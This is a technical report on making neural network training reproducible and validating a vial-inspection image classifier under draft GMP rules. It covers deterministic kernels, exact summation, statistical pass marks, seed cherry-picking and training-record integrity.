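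Random numbers cause larger differences. The same seed gives the same sequence only if the generator is also the same, and an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each use a different one. On an NVIDIA GPU, the numbers can also depend on how the software divides the work among threads. A *counter-based* generator fixes this by calculating each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence. In the vial pipeline, the decision whether to flip image 5,012 on the third pass would then depend only on the seed, the image number and the pass number, not on which GPU handled the image or when.

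The order of the training data can depend on the number of workers, meaning the processes or GPUs that share the job. A conventional data loader often gives each worker its own part of the data and its own random generator, so changing from two workers to four puts different images together in a batch. Donaghy and colleagues define one sequence for the whole run, then divide it among the GPUs. With four GPUs numbered 0 to 3, GPU 1 takes items 1, 5, 9 and so on. With two GPUs, the items are split differently, but each update still uses the same ones. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader with the same property, provided the recipe for preparing the data stays fixed. Such a loader alone cannot make the parameters match when the number of GPUs changes, because the GPUs would still group their sums differently.

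### How a last-digit difference becomes a different model

A difference in the eighth digit matters because it usually grows from one update to the next. If the gap between two runs widened by only 0.1% per update, it would be more than 70 billion times as wide after the vial classifier's 25,000 updates. Real growth is less regular, and it stops once the two models are simply different, but the calculation shows that even a very small growth rate can make a tiny difference large.

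Many networks also contain layers that replace negative values with zero and pass no gradient back through them. If a value is just above zero in one run and just below zero in the other, the first run adjusts parameters that the second leaves unchanged.

Rhyner and colleagues recorded this growth when they trained a language model with ordinary 4-bit arithmetic. For 40 updates, its loss matched that of a reference run bit for bit. They then changed the number of GPUs. The losses differed at update 41, and the largest difference before the run ended at update 200 was 4.2%.

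In a classic demonstration that does not depend on hardware, Summers and Dinneen showed in 2021 that changing even one bit of the starting parameters leads to a vastly different final model, as Conde and colleagues recount. Eliminating most sources of variation may therefore achieve very little, since a single remaining source can be enough to make the runs diverge. The resulting models may still perform about equally well overall.

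### Seeds and deterministic modes

Fixing the seeds is the weakest remedy. It costs almost nothing, but it does nothing about atomic additions or autotuning.

The next remedy is a framework's deterministic mode. PyTorch, which many engineers use to write training programs, has one that replaces non-deterministic operations with deterministic versions and stops with an error where none exists. Yang and colleagues point out that its guarantee holds only while the PyTorch release and the platform stay the same. Intel's oneMKL, a mathematics library for ordinary processors, also gives identical results only if the program, the processor instructions it uses and the number of threads all stay the same. Intel warns that keeping the instructions the same can more than halve the speed.

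AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's Primus training software, describes one such mode, which turns off atomic additions in the matrix library, uses one fixed pattern for combining results across GPUs, disallows non-deterministic kernels, and disables autotuning and automatic code optimisation. AMD lists a loss of speed for each setting but gives no percentages. Users also have to keep the number of GPUs, the division of work and the software versions unchanged.

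A deterministic mode may not cover every kernel. AMD ran a cut-down version of the language model DeepSeek-V4 twice with all the general determinism settings on, and found two groups of kernels that still made the runs differ. Both groups introduced differences only in the backward pass, the part of an update that calculates gradients. AMD got identical runs by turning off all the model's specially optimised kernels, but this configuration needed so much memory that it worked only on short texts. AMD describes it as a tool for checking correctness, not for training.

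NVIDIA offers a deterministic mode in Megatron Core, its software for training large language models. In a table comparing existing methods, Rhyner and colleagues report that the mode takes 2% more time, citing a post NVIDIA published in October 2026. According to the table, the mode makes repeated runs identical, including the backward pass. Results can still differ if someone changes how a batch is divided, the number of GPUs, how they share the work or the type of hardware, so training is repeatable but not bitwise reproducible. Using the mode can also require changing more than one setting. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to a training system that uses the closely related Megatron-LM, tells users to set three further variables and uninstall FlashAttention 3, a popular library of fast kernels.

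The 2% figure is encouraging for firms that train language models on NVIDIA hardware. An image classifier relies on different operations, so the figure is little guide to the vial firm's case, and the firm would have to time its own pipeline.

### Fixing the order of every sum

Engineers who write their own kernels can control the order of addition. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, describes how DeepSeek did this to make training repeatable and to keep each item's result the same regardless of its position in the batch.

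DeepSeek's engineers found that most of the variation arose in three parts of the backward pass. The first was the attention layers, which relate each part of a text to other parts and used atomic additions. The engineers gave each of the GPU's processing units its own subtotal and added the subtotals in a fixed order. The second was the layers that send pieces of text to specialised sub-networks on different GPUs, where several GPUs could write to the same memory at once. The engineers worked out the order of the pieces beforehand and gave each sending GPU its own space. The third was a matrix multiplication with so few outputs that its sums had to be split among processing units to keep it fast. The engineers stored the partial sums separately and combined them in a second step with a fixed order. They also replaced NVIDIA's standard matrix library and told the compiler not to rearrange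 arithmetic for speed.

DeepSeek says its deterministic kernels add "minimal performance overhead" but gives no overall figure. It lists easier debugging among the benefits, since engineers can trace hardware faults and sudden jumps in the loss more easily when training repeats. The report does not describe a test in which two makes of GPU produced the same model. AMD's trouble with the same architecture shows that a firm cannot call a type of model deterministic in general, because repeatability depends on the kernels used.

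Yang and colleagues give a clearer figure, reporting that holding the order of additions fixed can reduce performance by up to 20%. They reduced this loss by having a compiler arrange the additions in a balanced tree, which means adding neighbours in pairs, then adding the pair totals in pairs, and so on. Eight numbers need three rounds this way, instead of seven successive additions. Of the 27 kernels they tested, 19 came within 10% of the speed they had without a fixed order. They also wrote a checker that identifies which kernels will give identical bits, so that an autotuner can search for the fastest among them.

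Determinism causes a larger slowdown when language models generate text, which is part of some kinds of training. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 34.35% slowdown for deterministic generation in the SGLang software, compared with 61.5% for an earlier implementation by the company Thinking Machines Lab.

A fixed order may still give different bits on a different make of GPU. Rhyner and colleagues explain that manufacturers round the intermediate results of low-precision matrix multiplication differently.

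### Sums that are exact in any order

The strongest remedy is to avoid rounding until a sum is complete. The exact total does not depend on the order of addition, so rounding it once, by one rule, gives the same answer on any machine. Older methods do this by keeping a wide running total, which needs 2,098 bits for a plain sum of 64-bit numbers. One such method took up to 16 times as long as ordinary matrix multiplication.

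CertiSum, the method of Rhyner and colleagues, relies on ordinary arithmetic sometimes being exact. It applies to MXFP4, which stores numbers in blocks of 32. The numbers in a block share a scale, which is a power of two, and each number is that scale times 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. In units of half the scale, the magnitudes are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12.

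Matrix multiplication multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products. With a suitable unit, every product is a whole number, and the GPU adds them in 32-bit floating point. CertiSum checks whether

*|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ| < 2²⁴*

where *a* and *b* are the whole numbers to be multiplied. If so, no partial sum can reach 16,777,216, whatever the order and whatever the signs. The 32-bit format holds every whole number below that limit exactly, so the GPU never has to round. The two 1s in the example at the start disappeared only because the running total had already reached the limit. A separate check makes sure that the numbers are not too large or too small for the format in other ways.

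If all the blocks have the same scale, the largest possible product is 12 × 12 = 144, and 4,096 such products add up to only 589,824. But blocks can have different scales, and the unit has to be small enough for the smallest scale. If a block in each row has a scale 64 times the smallest, its whole numbers can be as large as 768. A single product can then reach 589,824, and 29 of them would exceed the limit.

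Adding up the absolute products for every output would take too long, so CertiSum starts with a rougher test. For each row of numbers, it records the sum of the absolute values, the largest absolute value and the sum of the squares. It can reuse these figures in every multiplication that involves the row. If the absolute values in row *a* add up to 10,000 and the largest in row *b* is 500, the total cannot exceed 5 million, and CertiSum certifies the result as exact. If the rough test fails, it tries two tighter ones, and if those fail, it recalculates the result by a slower method that is always exact. When several GPUs share a sum, they combine their exact subtotals before rounding.

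In training on web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results met the 24-bit condition. The saving is smaller than this suggests because CertiSum does not attempt certification for attention or for most gradient calculations. It sends these directly to the exact kernels, which do 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in an update.

Rhyner and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters for 200 updates on AMD MI350X and NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. They used one GPU and then four, with web text and then computer code. With CertiSum, the losses matched bit for bit at every update, as did the final parameters and the rest of the training state. With the manufacturers' arithmetic, the losses differed from the first update. The median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and the largest differences were 13.34% and 20.10%. In a separate test on AMD hardware, the researchers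 changed the number of GPUs and the division of work every 40 updates, and the CertiSum run still matched one that had stayed on a single GPU.

CertiSum added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time per update for larger inputs and 15.4% to 77.3% for smaller ones, compared with a version that used the same format without exact sums. Because 4-bit arithmetic is fast, CertiSum was still up to 1.24 times as fast as ordinary 16-bit training.

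The researchers tested CertiSum for only two hundred updates, but they also prove that the results must match if the kernels behave as assumed and every other operation gives the same results on both machines. A longer test would have had more chances to reveal a broken assumption.

To use this approach, the vial firm would need GPUs that support the 4-bit format, and it would have to show that a classifier trained this way still finds cracks. Image classifiers usually train with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, whose products take up far more of the 24 digits.

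### Comparing the costs

The reported costs have different baselines, so they give only a rough ranking.

| Method | What can change while the bits stay the same | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core's deterministic mode | Nothing | 2% more time | Rhyner and colleagues, citing NVIDIA |
| DeepSeek's own kernels | An item's position in a batch | "Minimal", with no figure | *DeepSeek-V4* |
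| EasyScale, a system from 2023 | The number of GPUs that share each batch | Under 1%, but 236% for image networks across types of GPU | Rhyner and colleagues |
| CertiSum | The number of GPUs, the division of work, and AMD or NVIDIA hardware | 11.8% to 60.5% more time for larger inputs | Rhyner and colleagues |
| An older exact method | The order of addition and the hardware | Up to 16 times as long for matrix multiplication | Rhyner and colleagues |

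EasyScale's figures are the most relevant to the vial firm because they include the kind of network that many image classifiers use. They suggest that making runs identical adds little overhead if training stays on one type of GPU, but considerable overhead if it moves between types.

Most of these methods come from people who train very large models, for whom a few per cent of extra time can be expensive. Suppose the vial firm's training takes ten hours on one GPU. A 2% slowdown adds 12 minutes, and even a 60% slowdown adds only six hours, which the firm would hardly notice in a project that lasts months. Keeping the conditions fixed would be a bigger burden. To repeat the run in five years, the firm would need the same type of GPU, the same driver and the same libraries, including any security flaws found in them by then.

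### A procedure for the vial classifier

The firm should try for repeatable training on one machine and leave different hardware alone unless it needs an outside check. Before the first run, its engineers fix the following:

1. The machine: one GPU of a stated model, with a stated driver version.
2. The software: one stored container image, which packages the operating system files, libraries and training code together.
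3. The starting point: the downloaded network, the values of the new last layer and the seed of every random generator.
4. The data: a saved list of the images in the order the program will use them, with random flips and brightness changes calculated from the seed, the image number and the pass number.
5. The arithmetic: deterministic mode on, autotuning and automatic code optimisation off, and the batch size and number format written down.

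Engineers should set deterministic mode to stop with an error when an operation has no deterministic version. Some software can give a warning instead and carry on, and a warning is easy to miss in a long log. The engineers can replace the operation, but they then have a different model and must test how well it performs.

AMD recommends deterministic mode for debugging and validation, and advises users to turn it off for production runs to regain speed. That advice makes sense for a company that rents thousands of GPUs. The vial firm should leave deterministic mode on for the run that produces the released model, because otherwise the released model will come from a different configuration than the one in which the firm showed that training repeats.

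To test whether training repeats exactly, the engineers do two full runs and restart the machine in between. After every 1,000 updates, the program calculates a hash of the parameters, which is a short code that will almost certainly differ if any bit differs. It also hashes everything else it would need to resume training, such as averages of recent gradients and the state of the random generators. It should hash the numbers themselves rather than the saved file, which may also contain a date. Each run of 25,000 updates gives 25 sets of hashes, and every set must match between the two runs. The engineers also stop a third run halfway, resume it from a checkpoint and check that it ends with the same hashes.

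Comparing loss curves is not enough to detect faults. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a training run at ByteDance in which a faulty kernel corrupted a few rows of parameters. The loss first differed from that of a correct run at update 3,081, by about 0.00001 on a loss of more than 4. Engineers later noticed a problem and spent five days on experiments without finding the cause. A tolerance wide enough to accept harmless rounding can also hide a real fault.

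The ByteDance fault appeared only with rare patterns of data, so a test of 100 updates could easily have missed it. Two full runs could also miss a fault. If a timing fault affected one run in ten, both runs in a pair would be unaffected 81% of the time. The firm can gather more evidence with little extra work by comparing hashes whenever it repeats a run for another reason.

If two runs differ, the engineers look for the first difference, because everything after it may be a consequence. Suppose the hashes match at update 7,000 and differ at update 8,000. The engineers resume both runs from update 7,000 and hash every update until they find the first mismatch. Then they go through that update in order:

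- If the image numbers differ, the cause is the data order.
- If the image numbers match but the pixels differ, the engineers should suspect the random changes or the software that reads the image files.
- If the pixels match but the scores differ, the likely cause is a different kernel.
- If the scores match and only the gradients differ, atomic additions are the first thing to check.

A fault that depends on timing may not reappear when training resumes. Zhou and colleagues' system, OpGuard, therefore records small fingerprints of the intermediate results during the original run, then finds the first operation at which two runs differ. The researchers report that it has helped diagnose 20 faults in ByteDance's production training and has cut diagnosis time from days to minutes.

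They also propose that engineers first fix the harmless sources of variation, such as seeds, data order and the choice of kernels, and then treat any remaining mismatch as a sign of a fault. A separate mode of OpGuard detected more than 21 cases in which hardware had silently produced wrong numbers. The vial firm's quality department could follow the same rule and investigate an unexplained mismatch as it would any other deviation. If the pipeline never repeated, the department could not tell a failing GPU from ordinary rounding.

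Making training runs identical is not worthwhile if it makes the classifier worse, for instance because the only deterministic version of an operation forces the engineers to use images so small that fine cracks disappear. It also has little value if the firm trains on rented computers and cannot control which GPU it gets. In both cases, the firm would do better to spend the time measuring how much performance varies from run to run.

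Even if the test succeeds, the firm should leave its user requirements as they are, because the GPU will eventually fail or go out of production. It can record that training repeated on a stated machine on a stated date. It should also keep several copies of the released parameters, since it may not be able to make them again.

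## Testing a training process whose results vary

If the vial firm's training does not repeat exactly, or does so only until the GPU fails, the firm has to rely on statistics. How much testing it needs depends on what it wants to claim. Testing the frozen model on enough vials can support a claim that it misses fewer than 2% of those with critical defects. The firm needs repeated training runs only if it wants to claim that the training pipeline reliably produces models that pass.

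*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* clearly separates claims about one trained model from claims about the training process. All its results come from one training run with unrecorded seeds. The paper argues that its count of the errors the system withheld is exact for that model and would not change if more models were trained with other seeds. Those extra runs would show whether similar classifiers reliably behave the same way.

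The vial firm's main use depends only on the first claim. The second matters if it wants shorter tests for retrained versions.

### How much runs differ

In 2020, Pham, Qian and colleagues trained image networks 16 times each with the same data, code and settings (*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*). LeNet5, a small early network, varied most: its accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%, and four of the 16 runs ended below 20%. Fixing every seed reduced the variation but did not remove it. With seeds fixed, a larger network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, because of the rounding and kernel selection effects described above. Its accuracy on photographs of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. Those percentages match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21, so the camel result may rest on very few images.

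Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), found that repeated training can produce models with nearly the same overall accuracy that still disagree on many individual images. They trained a common network, ResNet-50, several times on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The standard deviation of its accuracy was at most 0.10 percentage points, yet two models typically disagreed on nearly 15% of the test images. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, the accuracy for a single category varied up to 23 times as much as the overall accuracy. Chance alone could make it vary about ten times as much, because each category has only a hundredth of the images. Results for a rare group also varied more in a collection of celebrity portraits. Men with the attribute the model was looking for made up only 0.8% of the data, and the miss rate for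 men varied 4.6 times as much as the overall miss rate. Cracked vials are also rare, so the miss rate for them could vary between training runs even when overall accuracy is stable.

The closest match to the vial firm's method is a set of medical imaging experiments in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025). Like the firm, the researchers fine-tuned networks already trained on everyday photographs. They trained 50 models for each of 20 combinations of image set and network type, changing only the random starting values of the new last layer. A statistical test could distinguish only two of these 1,000 models from the best in their group. Yet the share of cases on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Two models picked at random would disagree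 less often. Some images were misclassified by every model, and more retraining would not reveal those errors.

The spread also differs widely between pipelines, even for similar tasks, so a firm cannot rely on a figure reported for another pipeline. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* reports accuracies from 29% to 53% across three seeds for a model that grades Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. *BrainFusionNet* reports accuracies from 99.75% to 99.87% across five seeds for a model that looks for tumours in brain scans.

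The results also may not cluster around an average. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned one language model three times with different seeds, and it scored 76.2, 76.4 and 68.7. Changing the seed also cut the model's success on one type of logic question from 84.7% to 17.3%. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes, but those differences turned out to be smaller than the effect of the seed. Image classifiers can collapse too, as LeNet5 did. If one run in ten collapsed, three trial runs would all look fine 73% of the time.

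Changing the training examples also changes a model's predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of models on different random resamples of the same chemical data. Across nine datasets, the models in a pair differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 points, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the molecules. These datasets had fewer than 5,000 training examples, and two resamples shared only about 40% of them, so the effect should be smaller for a firm that adds 10,000 images to 200,000.

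They also tested bagging, which means training several models on different resamples and averaging their outputs. With five models, it cut the disagreement by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy. Averaging five models that differed only in their seeds did not reliably help. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows that bagging can also make any learning method with bounded outputs stable across seeds. The vial firm could release an average of five networks. The combined model would still be frozen and have deterministic output, but the inspection computer would need to do about five times as much calculation for each vial.

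### Setting the pass mark

Under draft Annex 22, the firm sets a pass mark for each measure of performance and approves it in the same way as the description of intended use. The firm needs at least two pass marks, one limiting how many defective vials the classifier accepts and one limiting how many good vials it rejects, because a classifier that rejected every vial would meet the first.

The draft's "No decrease" rule applies Annex 11's general standard to the pass marks, which should be at least as high as the performance of the old process. Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people they want to replace. The vial firm has measured its inspectors' miss rate at 2%, but that figure is an estimate. Suppose the inspectors missed 20 of 1,000 vials with known faults. The 95% confidence interval for their true miss rate then runs from about 1.2%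 to 3.1%. If the true rate were 1.3%, a model that missed 1.8% would pass despite missing more faulty vials than the inspectors. The firm can guard against this by testing the inspectors and the model on the same vials, so that an unusually easy set lowers both miss rates, or by setting a limit below 2%.

PIC/S does not say whether the measured miss rate or the upper end of its confidence interval has to be under the limit. The draft calls only for enough test data to calculate the results "with adequate statistical confidence", both overall and in each subgroup. The calculations below use the cautious reading, that the upper end should be under the limit.

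The firm should set a pass mark for each subgroup, and these marks can differ. For example, the model might miss 9 of 900 defective vials from line 1 and 6 of 100 from line 2. Its overall miss rate would be 1.5%, which looks better than the inspectors' rate, but its miss rate on line 2 would be 6%. Results for small subgroups vary most between training runs, so a model from a new run could have this fault even if the previous one did not.

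### How many vials and how many runs

If a model's true miss rate were exactly 2%, it would catch any one defective vial with probability 0.98, and all of *n* defective vials with probability 0.98ⁿ. The firm needs enough vials to make such a lucky result less than 5% likely:

*0.98¹⁴⁸ = 0.0503*

*0.98¹⁴⁹ = 0.0493*

If the model catches 149 out of 149 defective vials, the firm can claim with 95% confidence that the model's miss rate is below 2%. Good vials do not count towards the 149.

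The calculation assumes that the defective vials resemble those the line will produce, that the labels are right, and that the firm set the number of vials beforehand. It also assumes that the vials are independent, meaning that missing one does not change the chance of missing another. Ten photographs of one cracked vial are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. To a lesser degree, the same applies to 40 vials chipped in the same place by one misaligned guide rail.

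A test that allows no misses is short, but it fails many good models. A model with a true miss rate of 1%, half the inspectors' rate, would pass it only 22% of the time. With more vials, the firm can allow some misses:

| Result | What it supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 149 defective vials, no misses | Miss rate below 2% |
| 236 defective vials, 1 miss | Miss rate below 2% |
| 313 defective vials, 2 misses | Miss rate below 2% |
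| 1,000 defective vials, 12 misses | Miss rate below 2% |
| 3 training runs, all pass | At least 37% of runs pass |
| 10 training runs, all pass | At least 74% of runs pass |
| 59 training runs, all pass | At least 95% of runs pass |

On the 1,000-vial test, the model with a 1% miss rate would pass about 79% of the time. Three kinds of critical defect on two lines make six subgroups, and if each had its own no-miss test, the same good model would pass all six only about once in 8,000 attempts. The firm will have to collect more vials or justify looser limits for the rarest defects. It could crack some vials on purpose, though deliberate cracks may be easier to see than natural ones. AI-generated pictures of cracks are a worse option, since the draft advises against generated test data and would require a full justification for using it.

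The same formula gives the figures for training runs. If only 95% of runs passed, the probability of 59 passes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. At ten hours each, 59 runs would take 590 hours, or about 25 days on one GPU. The usual three seeds provide very little evidence. *A Systematic Multi-Dataset, Multi-Seed Evaluation of Preprocessing Strategies* notes that with three runs, the two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common significance test, cannot reach the 5% level whatever the results are.

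The 59 runs are valid evidence only if the firm draws the seeds at random beforehand, keeps the pipeline unchanged and includes every run it starts. The runs also have to be independent, which they would not be if a faulty GPU affected a whole week of them. All 59 models are trained on the same images and tested on the same vials, so the result supports only the claim that at least 95% of further runs on these data would pass this test. If the test vials happen to be easy, all 59 models are more likely to pass.

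A firm can learn more from a small number of runs if it records each run's miss rate, not only whether the run passed. If miss rates follow a bell curve, the firm can use ten runs to say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all runs fall below the ten-run average plus 2.91 standard deviations. With an average of 1.5% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points, that limit is about 1.8%. But the bell curve is a strong assumption, and neither LeNet5 nor the language model that collapsed would have satisfied it. Ten runs are therefore useful for learning about a pipeline, but they are weak evidence that it never goes badly wrong.

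A firm that wants to know whether a new training recipe beats the old one needs to run both several times. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of runs of each:

*n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²*

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference the firm wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Their σ was 4.4 points, so confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs of each recipe, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. For the vial firm, detecting a change of 0.1 points when σ is 0.1 would take 21 runs of each recipe.

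Some researchers use a rule that takes less computing and fix it in advance. *Nanopath* (2026), which describes a training system for models that analyze tissue images, measured the spread over six runs and set a fixed threshold for a reliable improvement at about 2.4 times the standard deviation. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), a study of eye photographs, an improvement counted only if the average gain exceeded the seed noise and all three seeds showed a gain. The paper reports that neither of its two new methods met the rule. Rules like these are good enough for deciding what to work on next, but three runs are too few to support a claim about reliability in a validation report.

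### Keeping the test data independent

All these calculations are invalid if the model was trained on data from the test vials or its developers have already seen them. To prevent this, draft Annex 22 lets the firm either collect the test data after training has finished or set them aside from the full collection before training starts. If the firm sets them aside, the developers must never have had access to them, the system has to log every access and change, and no copies may exist elsewhere.

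The vial firm's engineers divided the 200,000 images themselves, so their test set would not meet this standard. The firm could ask an employee outside the project to collect new vials. If someone in a small firm has to do both jobs, the draft allows a person who may have seen the test data to work on training only alongside a colleague who has not.

The draft applies the rule to physical objects too, so separating the images may not be enough. If the camera takes several pictures of each vial and the firm divides the pictures at random, the same cracked vial can appear in both training and testing. The model may then recognise that vial rather than cracks in general. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) measured a similar effect. When images from the same patients appeared in both the training and test sets, accuracy averaged over the classes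 rose by 3.1 to 4.7 points for two networks. The standard deviation across training seeds was only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Close agreement between seeds therefore does not show that a test set is free of contamination.

The vial firm should split its collection at least by vial, and preferably by batch, because vials from one batch share glass, lighting and sometimes the cause of their defects. The FDA also gives data from different batches as an example of independent test data.

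Labels need special care when the pass mark is this low. If one inspector labels 1,000 vials that really have critical defects, about 20 will get the label "good". These will probably be the hardest to spot, and because the firm will not count them as defective, the measured miss rate will cover only the easier defects. The draft calls for labels with "a very high degree of correctness" and suggests checks by several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. A firm could examine each test vial under a microscope, which would be too slow for 200,000 vials but is realistic for a few thousand.

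Under the draft, firms would also have to record which data they used for testing, when, and how many times. It sets no maximum, but the count matters because developers learn from each test. Suppose they test a model, find that it misses cracks near the neck of the vial, fix that and test again on the same vials. The second result no longer shows how the model handles unfamiliar vials, because the developers have adapted it to these ones. An inspector can take the result at face value if the firm used its test set once, but if the log shows 14 uses, the inspector should ask whether the developers changed the model after any of the first 13.

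### Choosing the best of ten seeds

If the engineers train ten models with different seeds and release the one with the lowest miss rate on the test set, part of its lead will be luck, as with choosing among checkpoints. When the differences are pure noise and follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten results is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. If all ten models really miss 2.2% of critical defects and their test results have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the expected best result is about 1.7%. The firm would then report that the model is better than its inspectors when it is actually worse, and release it.

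If the differences are partly real, part of the winner's lead should remain on new vials. If half the variance comes from real differences and half from luck, about half the lead should remain.

Some published results are chosen this way. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a model that detects the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Its main table shows the best score from five seeds, 0.961 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the average was 0.934. The paper states that 0.961 is the maximum and uses the average to estimate expected performance, but a reader who saw only the main table would overestimate how well the model is likely to perform.

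Searching through more seeds makes the problem worse. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) tried up to 10,000 seeds on a standard set of small photographs, looking for unusually good and bad ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) cites a gap of 1.3 points between seeds in that work and examines whether such gaps would persist on new images. It found that they mostly would not for standard training on that set and on ImageNet, because the models had nearly the same underlying performance. Real differences appeared in some other settings, including when the learning rate was high enough to start lowering accuracy. Lockfisch and colleagues likewise found that a model's score on the validation dataset poorly predicted its score on the test set. A vial firm that searches for the best seed will probably get a misleading score and little real improvement.

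Drug laboratories call a similar practice *testing into compliance*. When a sample from a batch fails, the analyst keeps testing other portions until one passes, then reports only that result. If a bad batch has a 10% chance of passing each test, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tests.

A laboratory that retests is measuring the same batch again, whereas an engineer who changes the seed makes a new model, just as a manufacturer may reject one batch and make another. Training again after a failure is legitimate for that reason. The comparison with retesting is fair when the engineer keeps a favourable result and hides the failures that came before it. The draft annex makes those failures harder to hide by requiring a firm to document, investigate and justify any failure to meet the acceptance criteria and any test data it left out.

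The vial firm can avoid the problem with a simple procedure:

1. Before training, write down the ten seeds and the rule for choosing a model.
2. Train all ten models and choose one on the validation dataset. Set its threshold there too.
3. Record the choice, then test that model once on the test vials.
4. Report all ten runs, including any that crashed or that someone stopped early.

If the chosen model fails, the firm investigates and collects new test vials before it tests another candidate. To measure how much the pipeline's results vary, the firm can run the other nine models on the same vials as the chosen model after recording that model's result. It must not then switch to a model that did better.

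### The comparison with process validation

Manufacturers use process validation to show that a variable process gives reliable results. A firm fixes the settings and limits, makes several full-size batches (traditionally three) and shows that they all meet the specification. It then monitors later batches. A training run could be treated as a batch and the model as the product, though the analogy may be imperfect.

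Much of the method carries over. The vial firm should fix its pipeline and pass marks before the runs that count, include failed runs in the results, and investigate any run that behaves oddly. Three good runs are weak evidence by themselves, as three good batches would be if the firm did not also understand the chemistry and have measurements from within each batch.

That understanding is harder to get for training. A process engineer can usually expect a slightly higher temperature to have a slightly different effect, and can find the range in which the product stays acceptable. In training, changing one bit can produce a model that makes different mistakes. The firm therefore has less reason to trust conditions it has not tried, and must rely more on the number of runs. Few manufacturers could make 59 batches just to validate a process, but the vial firm could complete 59 training runs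 in under a month.

The products also differ in how they can be tested. A manufacturer often destroys the vials it tests, so it can test only a few from each batch and needs a reliable process for the ones patients receive. Testing does not use up a model, and every exact copy behaves the same on the same approved set-up, so the vial firm can thoroughly test the model it will use. It could even release a good model from a pipeline that fails half the time, provided it chose the model properly and tested it on fresh vials.

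The firm loses that advantage if it starts releasing retrained models after a shorter test. It would then depend on its training process as a manufacturer depends on its production process, and would need something like the 59 runs to justify this. Those runs would still not cover variation in the training images, though process validation often covers the equivalent variation between lots of raw material. All 59 models would come from the same 200,000 images, and the firm will probably retrain because it has new ones.

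## Keeping training records an inspector can trust

Evidence from repeated runs depends on complete records of those runs. If the vial firm started 80 runs, deleted the 21 that failed and reported 59 passes in a row, its statistics would be invalid. An inspector could discover the deletions only from the surviving records.

Under the FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), data become a GMP record when a firm generates them to satisfy a GMP requirement. Data from trying out learning rates probably fall outside that definition, while data from the ten runs in a validation protocol fall inside it. But if the firm can classify a run after it finishes, it can easily relabel a failed validation run as an experiment. The engineers should therefore declare each run as exploratory or as part of a protocol before it starts. They should keep at least a basic record of both kinds,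 because the FDA routinely asks for records that a firm did not create for GMP purposes if they contain GMP information.

### ALCOA+ applied to a training run

PIC/S's *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021) is a guide for inspectors and has no legal force of its own. A firm can apply its definitions of the nine ALCOA+ attributes to model training.

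Training jobs often run under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If four engineers know the password to an account called train-01, the log will record that train-01 started a run but not which engineer did, so the record is not *attributable*. The FDA objects to shared logins for this reason, and the 2025 draft of Annex 11, available as Part 11 Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11*, treats them as a violation of data integrity unless they are read-only. The firm can keep the service account if each engineer submits jobs under a personal login and the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, records that name as well. Similarly, if someone changes the label on image 5,012 from "defective" to "good", the record should show who did it, when and why, which is impossible if the labelling tool stores only the latest label.

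A record is *legible* if it is unambiguous and the firm has the software to use it, so a file of 25 million parameters can be legible even though nobody can read them all. A setting stored as "aug=2" stops being legible when the only engineer who knows what it means leaves. A picture of a loss curve is a poor substitute for the numbers behind it. The UK medicines regulator's *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (MHRA, 2018) advises firms not to replace a dynamic record, which the reader can search or plot again, with a static copy.

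For chromatography, a laboratory method that separates a sample into its components, the FDA takes *contemporaneous* to mean that laboratories should save the data after each injection of a sample, including aborted injections, and not wait until the end of the set. A training program should likewise write each event to permanent storage as it happens. If it keeps everything in memory until the end, a crash erases the evidence that the run existed. A spreadsheet that an engineer fills in on Friday for Monday's runs isn't contemporaneous either. PIC/S tells inspectors to be suspicious when several steps in a sequence have the same recorded time.

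Some training programs save every checkpoint under the same file name, so each one overwrites the last and destroys an *original* record. If the engineers compare ten checkpoints and keep only the best, nobody can check the comparison later. Each checkpoint needs its own name, in storage where files cannot be overwritten.

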